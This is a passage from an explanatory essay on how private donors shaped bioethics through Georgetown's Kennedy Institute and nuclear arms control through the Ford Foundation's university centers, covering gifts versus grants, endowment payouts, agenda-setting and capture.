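# How Donor-Funded University Centers Shaped Bioethics, Nuclear Arms Control and Internet Policy, and What This Means for AI Safety Programs

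## What is a donor-funded university center, and how can it steer a field?

A donor-funded university center is a research unit that private donors or charitable foundations paid to set up or mainly fund. Most centers work on problems that span several academic disciplines, such as medical ethics or nuclear arms control, and bring together professors, visiting fellows and students who would otherwise work apart. Such centers have existed in the United States for about a century. From the 1970s on, donors used them to study the ethics and policy of new technologies, starting with bioethics, then nuclear arms control and later the internet. Donors now fund university programs on the safety and social effects of AI, and the older centers are the closest precedent for how that money may shape the field.

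### Centers and departments

A department represents a discipline, such as history or physics. Its professors teach the degree courses, choose new colleagues (subject to a dean's approval) and often hold tenure, a permanent post that the university can end only for grave cause. A center has few of these powers. In the *Provost's Statement about the Establishment of Centers*, Harvard's provost, its chief academic officer, calls centers "flexible, time-limited organizational forms" that a university can launch, grow, shrink or close as intellectual opportunities change. Departments, by contrast, change or dissolve very slowly.

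The University of California's rules distinguish centers from departments. Under *Regents Policy 2307*, the chancellor who runs a campus appoints the director of each "organized research unit", normally a tenured professor. These units can use university money, outside money or both, but they have no faculty positions of their own and cannot confer professorial titles, so a professor who works at a center keeps a post in a department. Centers are also fairly simple to close. Under UC Santa Cruz's *Organized Research Unit Procedures*, a committee reviews each unit at least every five years, and any recommendation to close it goes to the chancellor. Another version of the campus rules, *Organized Research Unit (ORU) Procedures*, adds a "sunset review", which requires a unit to justify its continued existence after fifteen years and at every later review.

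The university holds the formal powers, while the donor decides whether the center is created and, later, whether to renew its funding. Practice is also looser than the rules suggest. Harvard's provost complains that some centers were created to meet a donor's interests without enough say from the faculty, and that some persist long after the intellectual case for them has weakened.

### Gifts, grants and endowments

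How much a donor can control money after giving it depends on whether it is a gift or a grant. The university promises no product in return for a gift. Under Harvard's *Gift vs. Sponsored Award Policy* (2011), the donor releases all control of the money, sets no deadline for spending it and cannot reclaim what is left over. The donor may still restrict a gift to an academic area, such as the ethics of genetics, and the university then decides what to do within that area. A grant, which Harvard calls a "sponsored award", pays for specified work over a set period. Under Harvard's *Gift vs. Sponsored Research Policy*, the funder gets a detailed budget, progress reports, approval over any change in key staff, and the ability to demand repayment if the work does not happen. The same document describes accountability for a gift as "more moral than legal" and for a grant as the reverse.

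Foundations call nearly everything they award a "grant", so the conditions matter more than the label. Core support is money that a center may spend on anything within its mission, including salaries and rent. Centers value it because project grants may not cover operating overhead, as Harvard Magazine's *Getting Centered* noted in 2002. A center without core support has to keep finding projects that funders want done.

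An endowment is a gift that the university invests and keeps, spending only part of its value each year. This yearly share, called the payout, is commonly around 4 to 5 percent. NACUBO, the association of American college and university business officers, and the investment firm Commonfund surveyed 657 institutions and found an average spending rate of 4.9 percent in fiscal 2025. An endowed center is a donor-funded center with its own endowment, which many donor-funded centers lack.

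A $10 million endowment with a 4.5 percent payout yields $450,000 a year. Full professors at US doctoral universities earned $184,361 on average in 2025–26 and assistant professors $105,052, according to the American Association of University Professors (AAUP 2026), so the yield would cover the salaries of 2.4 full professors or 4.3 assistant professors. At private, non-religious doctoral universities, where full professors earn $237,467 on average, it would cover 1.9. AAUP's *The Annual Report on the Economic Status of the Profession, 2025-26* (2026) reports average employer costs of $13,281 for retirement and $15,034 for medical insurance, which lower the national figure to about 2.1 full professors, with nothing left for an administrator, a conference or rent. Consistent with this estimate, UNC-Chapel Hill's *Standard on Endowment Types Gift Minimums* sets a minimum of $5 million for the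 only kind of professorship that can create and fully fund a new senior post.

The payout is this low because the principal has to keep up with prices. Endowments in the NACUBO survey earned an average of 7.7 percent a year over the ten years to mid-2025. Paying out 4.5 percent leaves 3.2 percent for growth, about the rate at which consumer prices rose over the same decade. If a donor instead let a center spend the whole $10 million over ten years, the center would have at least $1 million a year, more than twice as much, but the money would then run out. The choice between a smaller permanent income and a larger temporary one affects how long the donor's original question guides the center's work.

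### How money steers research

Donors can change a field by deciding what gets studied, where and by whom, and they seldom need to tell scholars what to conclude. *Making the Peaks Higher (2024)* uses letters and minutes to reconstruct Stanford University's dealings with the Carnegie, Rockefeller and Ford foundations between 1910 and 1960, which show most of these methods in use. Its main finding is that at crucial moments the money reached Stanford before the university had any expertise in the relevant field.

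The most basic of these means is naming the problem. In 1920 Herbert Hoover, a Stanford trustee who had organized food relief in Europe during the First World War, proposed a Food Research Institute to the Carnegie Corporation, then the largest American foundation. The subject was new to American universities, and Stanford had little record in it. That summer Hoover made his case to the foundation's president and one of its trustees. In January 1921 its board approved $704,000, nearly $12 million in 2023 money, and the institute opened that July. Once a university has an institute for food research with its own budget, scholars can specialize in the subject.

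Universities can also help set the agendas that donors fund them to pursue. In this case, the idea came from the recipient's side. The same is partly true of the Ford Foundation's funding for the behavioral sciences, a term for psychology and neighboring fields. Stanford's president, Wallace Sterling, advised a Ford planner on the foundation's programs in January 1950, months before Ford chose Stanford as a grantee.

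Donors can also steer a field by choosing the host and the director, and at Stanford their confidence in administrators counted for more than scholarly merit. Carnegie trusted Hoover's skill as an administrator, but the institute's director, Alonzo Taylor, had to be recruited from the University of Pennsylvania. Ford took no applications for its behavioral sciences funding. It picked thirteen universities and a national research council and set aside $3 million for them. A foundation official told Sterling, Stanford's president, that Ford's advisers had rated the university more highly "because of you and their expectations of you". Stanford had its $100,000 by the end of October 1950, but Sterling didn't form a faculty committee to help divide it until the following spring. The committee then conceded that psychology was the only social science at Stanford in a relatively good position.

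Stanford rose from about fifteenth in academic rankings in the mid-1950s to third by some measures a decade later. This is limited evidence for the power of foundation money, because *Making the Peaks Higher* follows only one university, which won large grants and flourished during a boom in California's population and economy. The paper shows that the money came before the expertise, but not how often foundations backed a promising president with little result.

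Donors also shape a field by paying for fellows, the visiting or early-career scholars who fill a center that cannot appoint professors. A fellowship lets a young historian or physicist spend a year or two on the center's subject and then carry it into a job elsewhere. Through this selection effect, a field can shift even if no researcher changes a view, because some get funding and others do not. Fellows are also less protected than professors. In *Faculty Governance and Special-Interest Centers*, published by the American Association of University Professors, the association's former general secretary Mary Burgan recalls that the Ford Foundation and others helped start centers for the study of world regions during the Cold War. Most began on short grants that needed frequent renewal, so many of the staff never got tenure, and their academic freedom suffered.

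Libraries and journals shape a field more slowly. Herbert Hoover founded a war library at Stanford in 1919, and its collection, now part of the Hoover Institution, still draws historians of the twentieth century. Scholars tend to write about subjects they can find documents on, so a collection can influence what they study. Journals influence which work is accepted. Editors at established journals may not know what to do with a paper from a young field, so whoever pays for the first specialist journal helps decide what counts as a contribution.

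Donors' influence is hardest to see in what they decline to fund, because work that was never done leaves few traces. Medical education is a rare case where the effect can be measured. The General Education Board, a Rockefeller foundation, was the main private funder of American medical schools, and for years one official, Abraham Flexner, could veto its grants to them. Over its lifetime the board gave medical schools more than $94 million, of which less than $1 million went to the Great Plains, the Rockies and the Pacific Coast combined, and none to California. After Flexner left in 1928, it made no medical education grants to universities that had not already received one, which reinforced the early pattern. This example concerns regions rather than research questions, but a funder that dominates a small field can leave a question unfunded in the same way, without ever deciding against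 it.

### Agenda-setting and capture

Agenda-setting is influence over which questions a field studies. Capture is worse: a captured center's work reliably serves the interests of its funders, or of those it studies, whether or not anyone intends this. A donor can set an agenda without capturing a center. Suppose a grain company gives a university a restricted gift for an institute of food policy. The gift ensures that scholars there will study food, but it gives the company no contractual means of deciding whether they find that grain subsidies help the poor. The university spends the money as it sees fit within the subject. The professors hold tenure in their departments, and their reputations depend on economists elsewhere, who have no reason to favor the company.

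The separation holds less well where scholars depend on the next payment. A fellow on a two-year contract, or a director whose core support runs out in eighteen months, has reason to avoid offending donors even if no gift agreement mentions it. This pressure can show in small courtesies, before any finding is at stake. In 1955, while Stanford was seeking money from the Ford Foundation for its medical school, an assistant to the president asked the business school's dean to take seriously an invitation to a forum run by Henry Ford II, the foundation's chairman. The dean sent a professor of accounting. Of the forty-five private universities in line for the medical money, only one other sent anyone.

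The question a center is set up to study can also assume part of the answer. A center for arms control, which aims to limit and stabilize stocks of weapons, starts from the premise that the weapons will remain, whereas a center for disarmament would aim to abolish them. Scholars at an arms control center may be honest and still never test that premise. Some donors go further and specify the conclusion. In 2006 a group of Illinois businesspeople proposed an Academy on Capitalism and Limited Government at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. The faculty senate found that its terms did not adequately protect academic freedom and faculty control, and the academy moved out of the university to a separate fundraising foundation. Burgan's AAUP essay contrasts the academy with the University of Chicago's institute named for the economist Milton Friedman, which the faculty proposed, and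 whose founders tied it to his empirical method but kept it separate from his policy views.

Defenders of donors sometimes argue that professors have interests too, so a benefactor's bias merely joins the others. Burgan rejects this as an excuse for giving up on disinterested research. The argument somewhat weakens the idea that a field without donors would choose its questions neutrally. It does much less to answer the worry about capture, because a donor, unlike a biased professor, can withhold next year's salaries.

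### Three fields

The comparison rests on three fields whose centers began with private money:

| Year | Field | Early donor and host |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Bioethics | The Joseph P. Kennedy Jr. Foundation paid for an institute of ethics at Georgetown University |
| 1973 | Nuclear arms control | The Ford Foundation began paying for arms control centers at Harvard and other universities |
| 1997 | Internet policy | The Berkman family endowed a center on the internet and society at Harvard Law School |

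Each field grew up around technologies that raised questions no university department was set up to answer, such as organ transplants and life support, nuclear missiles, and the commercial internet. In each, private donors paid early, while universities were still unsure whether the subject deserved a place. Arms control fits this pattern least well, because nuclear weapons were nearly thirty years old by 1973 and strategists had long been writing about them at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the Air Force and that Ford money had helped to establish. Ford's centers gave that existing subject a place in universities. The three cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because all of them left institutions that survive today, while centers that failed in their first decade rarely leave an archive or attract a historian.

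## What did the Kennedy money lead bioethics to study?

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, such as when doctors may stop treatment or what researchers owe the people they experiment on. In July 1971 Georgetown University, a Jesuit university in Washington, D.C., opened what is now called the Kennedy Institute of Ethics with money from the Joseph P. Kennedy Jr. Foundation. The institute created the field's first library, first encyclopedia and best-known method. The foundation had focused on intellectual disability for the previous two decades, so Georgetown is a good place to look for a donor's concerns in the work of a young field.

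### A doctor and a family foundation

The idea came from André Hellegers, a Dutch-born obstetrician who joined Georgetown in 1967 after years of research on fetal physiology. A Catholic, he had served on the papal commission on birth control. According to *Bioethics Centers*, an encyclopedia entry on the field's institutions, he worried that ethical questions in reproductive medicine came up mainly at conferences and professional meetings and did not get sustained scholarship. He proposed a center for reproductive ethics to Georgetown's president, Robert Henle, and in December 1970 they approached the Kennedy Foundation.

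The foundation was focused on intellectual disability before it funded Georgetown. At a conference on abortion in the late 1960s, Eunice Kennedy Shriver, a sister of President John F. Kennedy, said the foundation had spent twenty years putting almost all its resources into child health and development, hoping to prevent or ease what was then called mental retardation (*NER Washington forum; Abortion, part 1*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting). It had set up research centers at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and three other institutions. The University of Chicago alone received $1.5 million for research and a pledge of $700,000 for clinical services and training, more than Georgetown would get (*The Kennedy Foundation Grant to the University of Chicago*, Sargent Shriver Peace Institute).

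*André Hellegers, o surgimento da Bioética e o Instituto Kennedy de Ética* (Sardenberg, Paixão Junior and colleagues, 2024) traces the private ties between Hellegers and the Kennedys through Robert Cooke, the head of pediatrics at Johns Hopkins, where Hellegers had worked. Cooke had two severely disabled daughters and was close to Eunice Shriver and her husband Sargent, a Democratic politician. Hellegers had a brother with an intellectual disability caused by a lack of oxygen at birth. Eunice Shriver's sister Rosemary had suffered lasting harm from a lobotomy. Hellegers and the Kennedys therefore cared about related questions before any money changed hands, so a topic they both favored can't simply be attributed to the donor's influence.

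The Shrivers may even have broadened the plan. Hellegers's proposal concerned reproduction, but the institute opened as the Joseph and Rose Kennedy Institute for the Study of Human Reproduction and Bioethics. In a letter to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, Shriver (1973) wrote that "we incorporated Bioethics into the framework of research" at Georgetown, because he shared Lederberg's view that every course of action raises moral problems. This deserves some caution, since Shriver was a donor describing his own role. Hellegers had also been thinking about human experiments and the care of the dying, as well as reproduction.

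### What the grant paid for

In April 1972 Sargent Shriver, temporary chairman of the institute's advisory board, told its members in a progress report that the grant was $1.35 million, roughly $10 million in 2023 money (Kennedy Foundation, 1972). The grant was to finance a new building, still some years off, and it already paid four of the five ethicists working in rented rooms beside the campus, while Georgetown paid the fifth.

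The sum could not have paid for all this for long. Shriver wanted four more senior scholars at $25,000 a year each. An endowment of $1.35 million with a 4.5 percent payout would have supported two of them and part of a third, with nothing left for a building. The institute needed other funders almost from the start, and The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, attributes its later growth to public and private grants. Shriver was already seeking federal support. Federal officials were about to pick five more national centers for the study of population, and he thought Georgetown stood out because it could also study the ethics of population proposals.

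Two professorships carried the Kennedy name, and both were in Christian ethics. James Childress held the Joseph P. Kennedy Sr. chair from 1975 to 1979, according to *Careers in Bioethics*. The Jesuit theologian Richard McCormick held the Rose F. Kennedy chair.

Four of the institute's five ethicists were Roman Catholics, and the fifth, LeRoy Walters, was a Mennonite. In an apologetic postscript to his letter, Shriver promised that the next appointments would include Protestants and Jews, and explained that the institute had begun with the people it could reach. It applied no doctrinal test, but it was started by a Catholic doctor at a Jesuit university, backed by a Catholic family, so the scholars within reach were mostly Catholic. This imbalance did not last. Jewish and Muslim scholars came as visiting researchers during the 1970s, and philosophers later outnumbered theologians in the field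 as a whole. Walters thinks theologians retreated partly because the Vatican's criticism of Catholic theologians in bioethics scared off younger ones.

### The center that stayed outside

The Hastings Center, the other founding institution of bioethics, had no family backing it and was not part of a university. Its founder, Daniel Callahan, was a philosopher with a Harvard doctorate who had spent seven years as a magazine editor. While writing a book on abortion, he found that he needed law, medicine and social science as much as philosophy. In 1969 he and Willard Gaylin, a psychoanalyst at Columbia University, set up the center in their home town of Hastings-on-Hudson, near New York City. They kept it independent because they feared a university would pull its staff back into separate disciplines. Georgetown's institute accepted that risk. It set up professorships and a degree program with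 the philosophy department, and it could offer scholars tenure in an established department, which Hastings could not.

Callahan also disliked universities, which he called "rather stifling" in *An Interview with Dr. Daniel Callahan, Bioethics Pioneer*. He preferred small meetings where scholars brought their families and sat around the pool. For a project on the control of behavior, which included psychosurgery, he invited psychiatrists and brain researchers who disliked one another and got them drunk together the night before.

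A center independent of a university still depended on funders. When foundation officers told Callahan that they had no program for his subject, he learned to ask whether they were struggling to care for elderly parents or had adult children who could not conceive. He said this worked four or five times, with the officer finding money in a side fund. The method must have favored questions about dying and infertility, which foundation officers face in their own families, over the effect of biology on society as a whole, which is harder to make a case for in conversation.

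*Strategic Ambiguity* (Schütz 2023) traces what happened to those larger questions at the Hastings Center. In 1973 the center started the *Hastings Center Studies*, a journal for long, reflective work, alongside the shorter *Hastings Center Report*. It closed the *Studies* after two volumes. Decades later Callahan complained that the broad stream of early bioethics, which asked what the new biology would do to society, had given way to a narrow clinical one concerned with matters such as better consent forms. He said the broad stream had been "the harder one to get money for". This account relies on Callahan's recollections, and he had reason to regret the fate of his own program. But Hastings had neither the Kennedys as founders nor a medical school, and its agenda narrowed too. Kennedy money cannot explain that, although funders' preferences in general might.

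### The donor's cause in the work

The foundation announced its Georgetown grant in the autumn of 1971. That October it also held a symposium in Washington on human rights, retardation and research. According to Zarrillo (2022), in *Choices on Our Conscience Symposium Publications*, the foundation premiered a film there that it had paid for, *Who Should Survive?* The film, which drew on two cases at Johns Hopkins Hospital, dramatizes the death of a baby with Down syndrome and a blocked intestine whose parents refuse surgery to clear it. Most of the public response was critical of the parents and of the physicians who stood by.

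Antommaria (2006) argues in *Who Should Survive?* that this reaction was unexpected. Medical technology made the dilemma possible, but the reaction came most immediately from a new understanding of what people with Down syndrome could do, based partly on evidence that life in institutions also harmed normal children. On this account, the foundation chose a case that let the public express an opinion that had changed for other reasons, which is a fairly clear example of agenda-setting.

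Disability remained a subject at the institute. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' program for a hearing about disabled newborns shows that McCormick, who held the Rose F. Kennedy chair, spoke on ethics alongside the director of the National Down's Syndrome Congress. The philosopher Robert Veatch, who directed the institute from 1989 to 1996, was a founding editor of a newsletter on ethics and intellectual disability that first appeared in 1995. Georgetown University Library's *The Kennedy Institute of Ethics*, an exhibition from the institute's archive, gives disability a prominent place throughout the institute's history. The exhibition celebrates the institute's fiftieth anniversary and might overstate the continuity, but the hearing and the newsletter are documented.

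Reproduction was even more prominent at the start. By 1974, two of the institute's three divisions, the Center for Population Research and the Laboratories for Reproductive Biology, dealt with birth and population. The third was the Center for Bioethics.

Hellegers's own writing can be roughly sorted by topic. Of the 144 publications on ethics that Sardenberg and colleagues attribute to him, 47 concern abortion, contraception, family planning or population policy, 23 research on human subjects and consent, 11 euthanasia, and 4 the allocation of medical resources. The other 59 cover miscellaneous topics such as theology and teaching. Only 12 of the 144 appeared before 1971. His interest in birth control and the fetus was well established by then, so the institute seems to have changed how much he wrote about ethics far more than what he wrote about. He reached his conclusions independently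 of his church, attacking the scientific basis of the papal ban on artificial contraception while opposing the legalization of abortion.

### What the scholars built

A good part of the institute's influence came from reference resources that were not in Hellegers's original proposal. The early literature on medical ethics was scattered across journals of philosophy, theology, law and medicine, and was hard to find before computers. In 1973 the institute formally established a library for the field, and its librarians then compiled a *Bibliography of Bioethics*. Warren Reich, one of the institute's first five scholars, edited the *Encyclopedia of Bioethics*, which covered more than 300 terms and topics. An electronic database of the literature followed in 1978.

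Sargent Shriver had reported most of these plans with pride in April 1972, so the donor knew about them. The first grant did not cover everything. The library project alone needed about $75,000 a year, which Shriver was still trying to find. The initiative seems to have come from scholars who needed the tools. The tools also had effects that a donor could hardly have planned, because anyone who compiles a bibliography of bioethics has to decide, article by article, what counts as bioethics.

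From 1975 the institute also taught bioethics to newcomers in an intensive summer course, at first for health professionals and later also for philosophers, hospital chaplains and policymakers. The lectures introduced them to principlism, an approach that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Beauchamp and Childress ask a doctor facing a hard case to consider four principles: respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. None automatically overrides the others, so the doctor has to work out what each requires in the particular case and then weigh them.

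In *An Interview with Tom Beauchamp, Early Bioethics Innovator*, Beauchamp told Galt how he was recruited. He was a young philosopher at Georgetown when he and Hellegers, who both worked on Saturdays, began having lunch together. Hellegers brought the medical problems and looked to Beauchamp for the ethics. Beauchamp moved his office to the institute but kept his tenure in the philosophy department. In his account, the donor appears only as the source of the institute's money. Childress held a Kennedy chair while he and Beauchamp were finishing their book. The foundation therefore helped pay for the most influential method in bioethics, though as far as the evidence shows, it never asked for one.

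As the theory spread, its inventors also lost control of how people presented it. Beauchamp distinguished the theory in the book from the version that speakers put on a conference slide and explain in a minute or two. A man from Pakistan once complained to him that medical students had to learn the four principles for their exams but that nobody knew what the principles implied.

### Two meanings of one word

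The word "bioethics" had a rival meaning when the institute adopted it. Van Rensselaer Potter, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, used it in 1970 and 1971 to mean a union of biology and human values that would help humanity survive. His concerns included population growth, wildlife and consumption. Georgetown's scholars applied the word to doctors and patients, experiments on people, and the beginning and end of life.

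The news site BioEdge reproduces Sargent Shriver's later remark that he had proposed the word "bioethics" himself, and that it was as easy "as falling off a log". In *The Word "Bioethics"*, Reich (1995) concluded from his own inquiry that the word originated in both Wisconsin and Georgetown, and that the two camps clashed from the start. Georgetown's meaning prevailed over Potter's, which remained marginal. *Ethics and Policymaking*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Potter later tried calling his idea "global bioethics", without success.

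Money may partly explain why Georgetown's sense of "bioethics" prevailed over Potter's. Potter had a book, while Georgetown had salaried scholars, a library and an encyclopedia under way, all using the word in one sense. The Library of Congress had adopted "bioethics" as a subject heading by 1974, but according to Schütz, it cited an essay by Callahan, who worked at Hastings and did not much like the term. Reich first meant to call the Georgetown reference work an encyclopedia of *medical* ethics.

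Reich also concluded, to his surprise, that Hellegers had held a global view of bioethics much closer to Potter's than historians had recognized, and that the narrower model belonged to the Georgetown scholars around him. If so, neither the founder's wishes nor the donor's building could determine how the field's members used the word "bioethics." Reich was a veteran of the institute writing in its journal, but this finding hardly flatters his colleagues.

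### Choice and justice

Critics of American bioethics have long complained that it prizes individual choice and neglects social justice. Some of the field's founders agree in part. Walters, the Mennonite among the first five scholars, said in a 2004 interview with the US Department of Health and Human Services, published as *LeRoy Walters*, that people abroad worry that Americans raise autonomy "to a supreme status" and tend to neglect justice. He wanted to add solidarity, the idea that people share one another's burdens, to the list of principles. Callahan called principlism "the main reductionist agent" in the field, saying it blocked discussion of larger issues. A Brazilian critic cited by Sardenberg and colleagues goes further and dismisses Hellegers's bioethics as ignoring the poor. Reich has defended Hellegers against this kind of charge by pointing to his concern with poverty, but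 the criticism has some support, since only 4 of the 144 publications were on resource allocation.

None of this is clear evidence of the Kennedys' influence. The foundation's cause was people with intellectual disabilities, many of whom cannot make medical decisions for themselves, and its film showed parents making a fatal choice. A donor with those commitments had little reason to want a field built around individual choice. Callahan thought that autonomy prevailed because it suited the American understanding of individual rights.

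The sociologist John Evans offers another explanation, summarized on his UC San Diego faculty page, *John H. Evans*. He argues that bioethicists came to favor "thin" arguments, which roughly means arguments that take a few agreed ends for granted and ask how to serve them, over "thick" arguments about which ends are worth having. In his account, this happened mainly because the bureaucratic state became a consumer of bioethics. *A Sociological Account of the Growth of Principlism* (Evans 2000) connects the appeal of the principles to a Western idea of public decision-making, under which people far from a case must be able to understand and verify how it was decided. Four short principles suit an official who has to justify a ruling to people who weren't involved.

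### Government, courts and hospitals

The federal government gave bioethics much of its early work. In the late 1960s Senator Walter Mondale, whose concerns included genetics and the definition of death, called for a national commission on health science and society. Congress acted only after the public learned in 1972 of the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers had followed Black men with syphilis for decades without telling them they were in an experiment. Rumors that the government was also funding experiments on living fetuses added to the pressure, especially after the Supreme Court's abortion ruling in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. The National Research Act of 1974 created a commission on the protection of human research subjects. *Bioethics Committees and Commissions* counts it as the first of six general federal bioethics commissions over the next thirty years. *Building the Next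 Bioethics Commission* (Capron, 2017) notes that Congress wanted the commission to examine research questions beyond those raised by Tuskegee, and had it report to both Congress and the executive branch.

The commission's recommendations carried unusual weight because the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare had 180 days to accept them or give reasons for refusing. Its *Belmont Report* of 1978 based research ethics on respect for persons, beneficence and justice, and guided the revision of federal research rules. Scholars who wanted to influence policy in the 1970s had good reason to write about consent and experiments. Walters had written his dissertation on the theory of just war, but he produced two papers for the commission, one of them on fetal research. In his case the government influenced which questions he studied, though he recalled feeling "totally free" to reach his own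 conclusions.

Congress also influenced which questions the commission left out. Walters regretted that Congress had never asked the commission to examine unequal access to health care, and that the commission gave the subject only a small, late study. A second commission studied the subject in the early 1980s. Beauchamp, who wrote most of the *Belmont Report*, recalled that the commissioners had concluded that ordinary medical practice needed regulation much as research did. They did not recommend it because they expected Congress to reject the idea, and perhaps four years of their other work along with it.

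Courts and hospitals also pushed bioethics toward practical questions. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in the Karen Ann Quinlan case that a patient who could no longer decide kept the right to refuse life-sustaining treatment, and that a parent could exercise it for her. Fifteen years of intense policy and scholarly work on the end of life followed, according to *Public Policy and Bioethics*. By the 1980s universities were placing many new bioethics centers in academic medical centers. From the mid-1990s staff there felt pressure to publish in medical journals, which favored surveys and clinical studies over moral argument. Drug company money worried Walters by 2004, but it was much scarcer in the 1970s.

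The donor's influence is easiest to distinguish from the government's where the two wanted different things. The interest in research ethics came mainly from Congress. Nothing in Shriver's progress report of 1972 suggests that the foundation hoped for rules on experiments, and Hellegers wrote most of his work after the commission had made the subject urgent. The early concentration on disabled newborns and reproduction came from the foundation and from Hellegers. Principlism is harder to attribute to either side. Beauchamp and Childress had begun their book, on clinical medicine, well before Beauchamp joined the commission's staff, so the government did not commission it. Beauchamp also failed to persuade the commission to replace its principles with theirs. But the book and the commission's text then developed side by side, "like two ropes being intertwined", as Beauchamp put it. The two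 lists of principles also differ in a way that weakens a simple version of the government explanation, because the commissioners chose the broad idea of respect for persons and the Georgetown book narrowed it to respect for autonomy.

In other cases, the donor's influence is hard to separate from the government's. Senator Edward Kennedy, Eunice Shriver's brother, held the 1973 hearings that helped to produce the commission. At Harvard, $114,923 in federal humanities money matched a $57,461 Kennedy Foundation gift to develop a medical ethics course, the Harvard Crimson reported in *Medical Ethics To Be Taught In an Undergraduate Course*. The institute became a main source of bioethics staff for federal agencies, according to *LeRoy Walters's Legacy of Bioethics in Genetics and Biotechnology Policy* (2019). Those agencies often sought advice from people the foundation's money had helped to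 train or employ.

The surviving testimony comes more from the scholars than from the funders. Renée Fox, a sociologist, and Judith Swazey, a historian, interviewed 39 people in and around the field between 1997 and 2000, and the transcripts are open in Georgetown University Library's *Acadia Institute Bioethics Interview Collection*. Hellegers had died in 1979, and neither of the Shrivers was among those interviewed. The Kennedy Institute's administrative files, part of the library's *LeRoy Walters Papers*, are open only with the institute's permission. They are the most likely place to learn whether the foundation ever turned down a subject that Georgetown wanted to study.

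## What did the Ford Foundation's arms control centers study, and what did they leave out?

In nuclear arms control the donor approached the universities, unlike at Georgetown, where a doctor had approached the donor. In 1973 the Ford Foundation began paying Harvard, Cornell and other universities to train specialists in limiting nuclear weapons, a subject that had until then been left largely to the government and its advisers. Ford's centers gave the field fellowships, a standard textbook and its leading journal, and many of their fellows went on to jobs in Washington. Critics say the centers also taught a generation to ask how the superpowers could manage their arsenals safely, and seldom how they could get rid of them.

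### Government money, open and secret

For two decades after the Second World War, the government paid for much of the university research on war and security, some of it in secret. The secret money came from the Central Intelligence Agency and, before that, its wartime predecessor, and most of it went to Princeton and Yale. Other scholars moved between their universities and RAND. From 1960, Jason, a group of mostly physicists, spent its summers advising the government. During the Vietnam War, its members developed an electronic barrier to detect and destroy troops moving south from North Vietnam. The government chose the questions for this kind of work and could keep the results secret.

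A foundation could pay for similar expertise without being the client. McGeorge Bundy, Ford's president from 1966 to 1979, made this case in 1984, saying that government agencies "do not always encourage or reward research findings they find unwelcome". In *MacArthur doubles the money for research on arms control*, a June 1985 news report in Physics Today, Jerome Wiesner, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said that university programs on security had never had much money "except for those that are captive of the Defense Department".

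The change was less sharp than these remarks suggest. Ford had supported arms control research since the early 1960s, including a study group of Harvard and MIT professors. From 1963 it also financed the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, which brought scientists from the two countries together for private talks. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the study until Ford's grant ran out in 1975, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*, a guide to its papers. Ford's centers also did some government work. By 1978 a fellow at Harvard had written a paper, under a contract with the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, on storing spent nuclear fuel. Bundy had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, and had advocated expanding the American war in Vietnam. *American Power and Philanthropic Warfare*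 describes relations between the big foundations and the American state as highly cooperative, and his career fits that description. Still, fellows funded by Ford did not need an agency's permission to publish.

### Bundy's program

Bundy and Doty knew each other from Harvard, where Bundy had been dean of the arts and sciences faculty. Doty had advised President Eisenhower on disarmament and had met Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, international meetings of scientists about the nuclear danger. Steven Miller, who edits the Harvard center's journal and pieced together its early history, writes that both men worried that the experts of the Second World War generation were growing old and nobody was training their successors. Some of those experts had learned about nuclear weapons by building them, which a student in 1973 could not do. *Our History*, published by the Belfer Center,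 as Harvard's center is now called, adds that Doty saw universities offering no courses on arms control. This overstates the gap a little, because three Stanford professors had started one in 1970. They had met at protests against the Vietnam War and found that the students there knew little about how governments make security policy.

According to local lore, Bundy and Doty sketched the plan on a napkin over a pitcher of martinis at a summer meeting in Aspen, Colorado. Miller thinks the story might be true. The paperwork had begun by October 1972, when Ford produced a paper on whether university centers were needed. In March 1973 its trustees appropriated $4.5 million, about $31 million in 2023 money and more than three times what the Kennedys had given Georgetown. The Ford Foundation's *Europe and the United States in a changing world* (1973), a review for that month's trustees' meeting,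 covered arms control, among other subjects.

Bundy made the program a personal priority and bypassed the foundation's normal procedures, according to Miller. Ford acted on its own initiative and picked a few universities that it thought could lead the field, much as it had done with its behavioral sciences money in 1950. Carl Kaysen, an economist and former government adviser, recalled that the trustees acted on the report of a panel of consultants that Bundy had convened. Kaysen sat on such a panel, but its report is dated July 1973, four months after the trustees' vote. Either the panel had given its advice earlier in some other form, or the trustees approved the money before receiving it.

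Accounts also differ on which universities Ford chose. In an obituary of Bundy, Kaysen recalled that Harvard received the first and largest grant, and that Stanford, Cornell and MIT received similar grants at about the same time and created new centers. Ford's annual report for 1973 lists Harvard, Cornell, MIT and the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva, but not Stanford. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation also dates its first Ford grant to 1973, but that grant paid for a course and a textbook, and a five-year grant for training and research followed a year later. The annual report is the best evidence, since Ford produced it at the time and Stanford's dates are consistent with it. Kaysen was also mistaken that Cornell's center was new, since the chemist Franklin Long had founded a Peace Studies Program there in 1970. Ford later supported centers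 in Britain and Australia.

Harvard, Bundy's old university, received $3 million, equal to two-thirds of the original appropriation, while Cornell received $400,000 over five years, or $80,000 a year. Harvard's professors had the connections to get the money without spending much time on proposals.

Ford's annual report described the purpose as training scholars and scientists who could give expert guidance, and "replenishment of the intellectual capital of fundamental concepts and doctrines in the field". Henry Kissinger, who had left Harvard for government and was by then secretary of state, joked about this at the Harvard center's inauguration. *The CSIA Seeks Stability at the K-School*, a 1982 article that Blinken, later secretary of state, wrote as a student journalist, reports that Kissinger asked the new group to rebuild the intellectual capital he had exhausted over the previous decade.

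### Fellows, a textbook and a journal

The Harvard center spent most of its money on people. Under Doty, its director, it supported eleven graduate and postdoctoral fellows in its first year. A year later it had a directing staff of four and 21 research fellows, and it hosted more than 400 fellows in its first quarter-century. Stanford put more effort into teaching at first. Its Ford-financed book, *International Arms Control: Issues and Agreements*, became the standard textbook. From 1983 the Carnegie Corporation paid for Stanford to bring in mid-career scientists, who until then had few ways to learn the politics of a subject they often argued about. Spangenburg's *How to Study Arms Control* reported that Sally Ride, the first American woman in space, would join the program when she left NASA.

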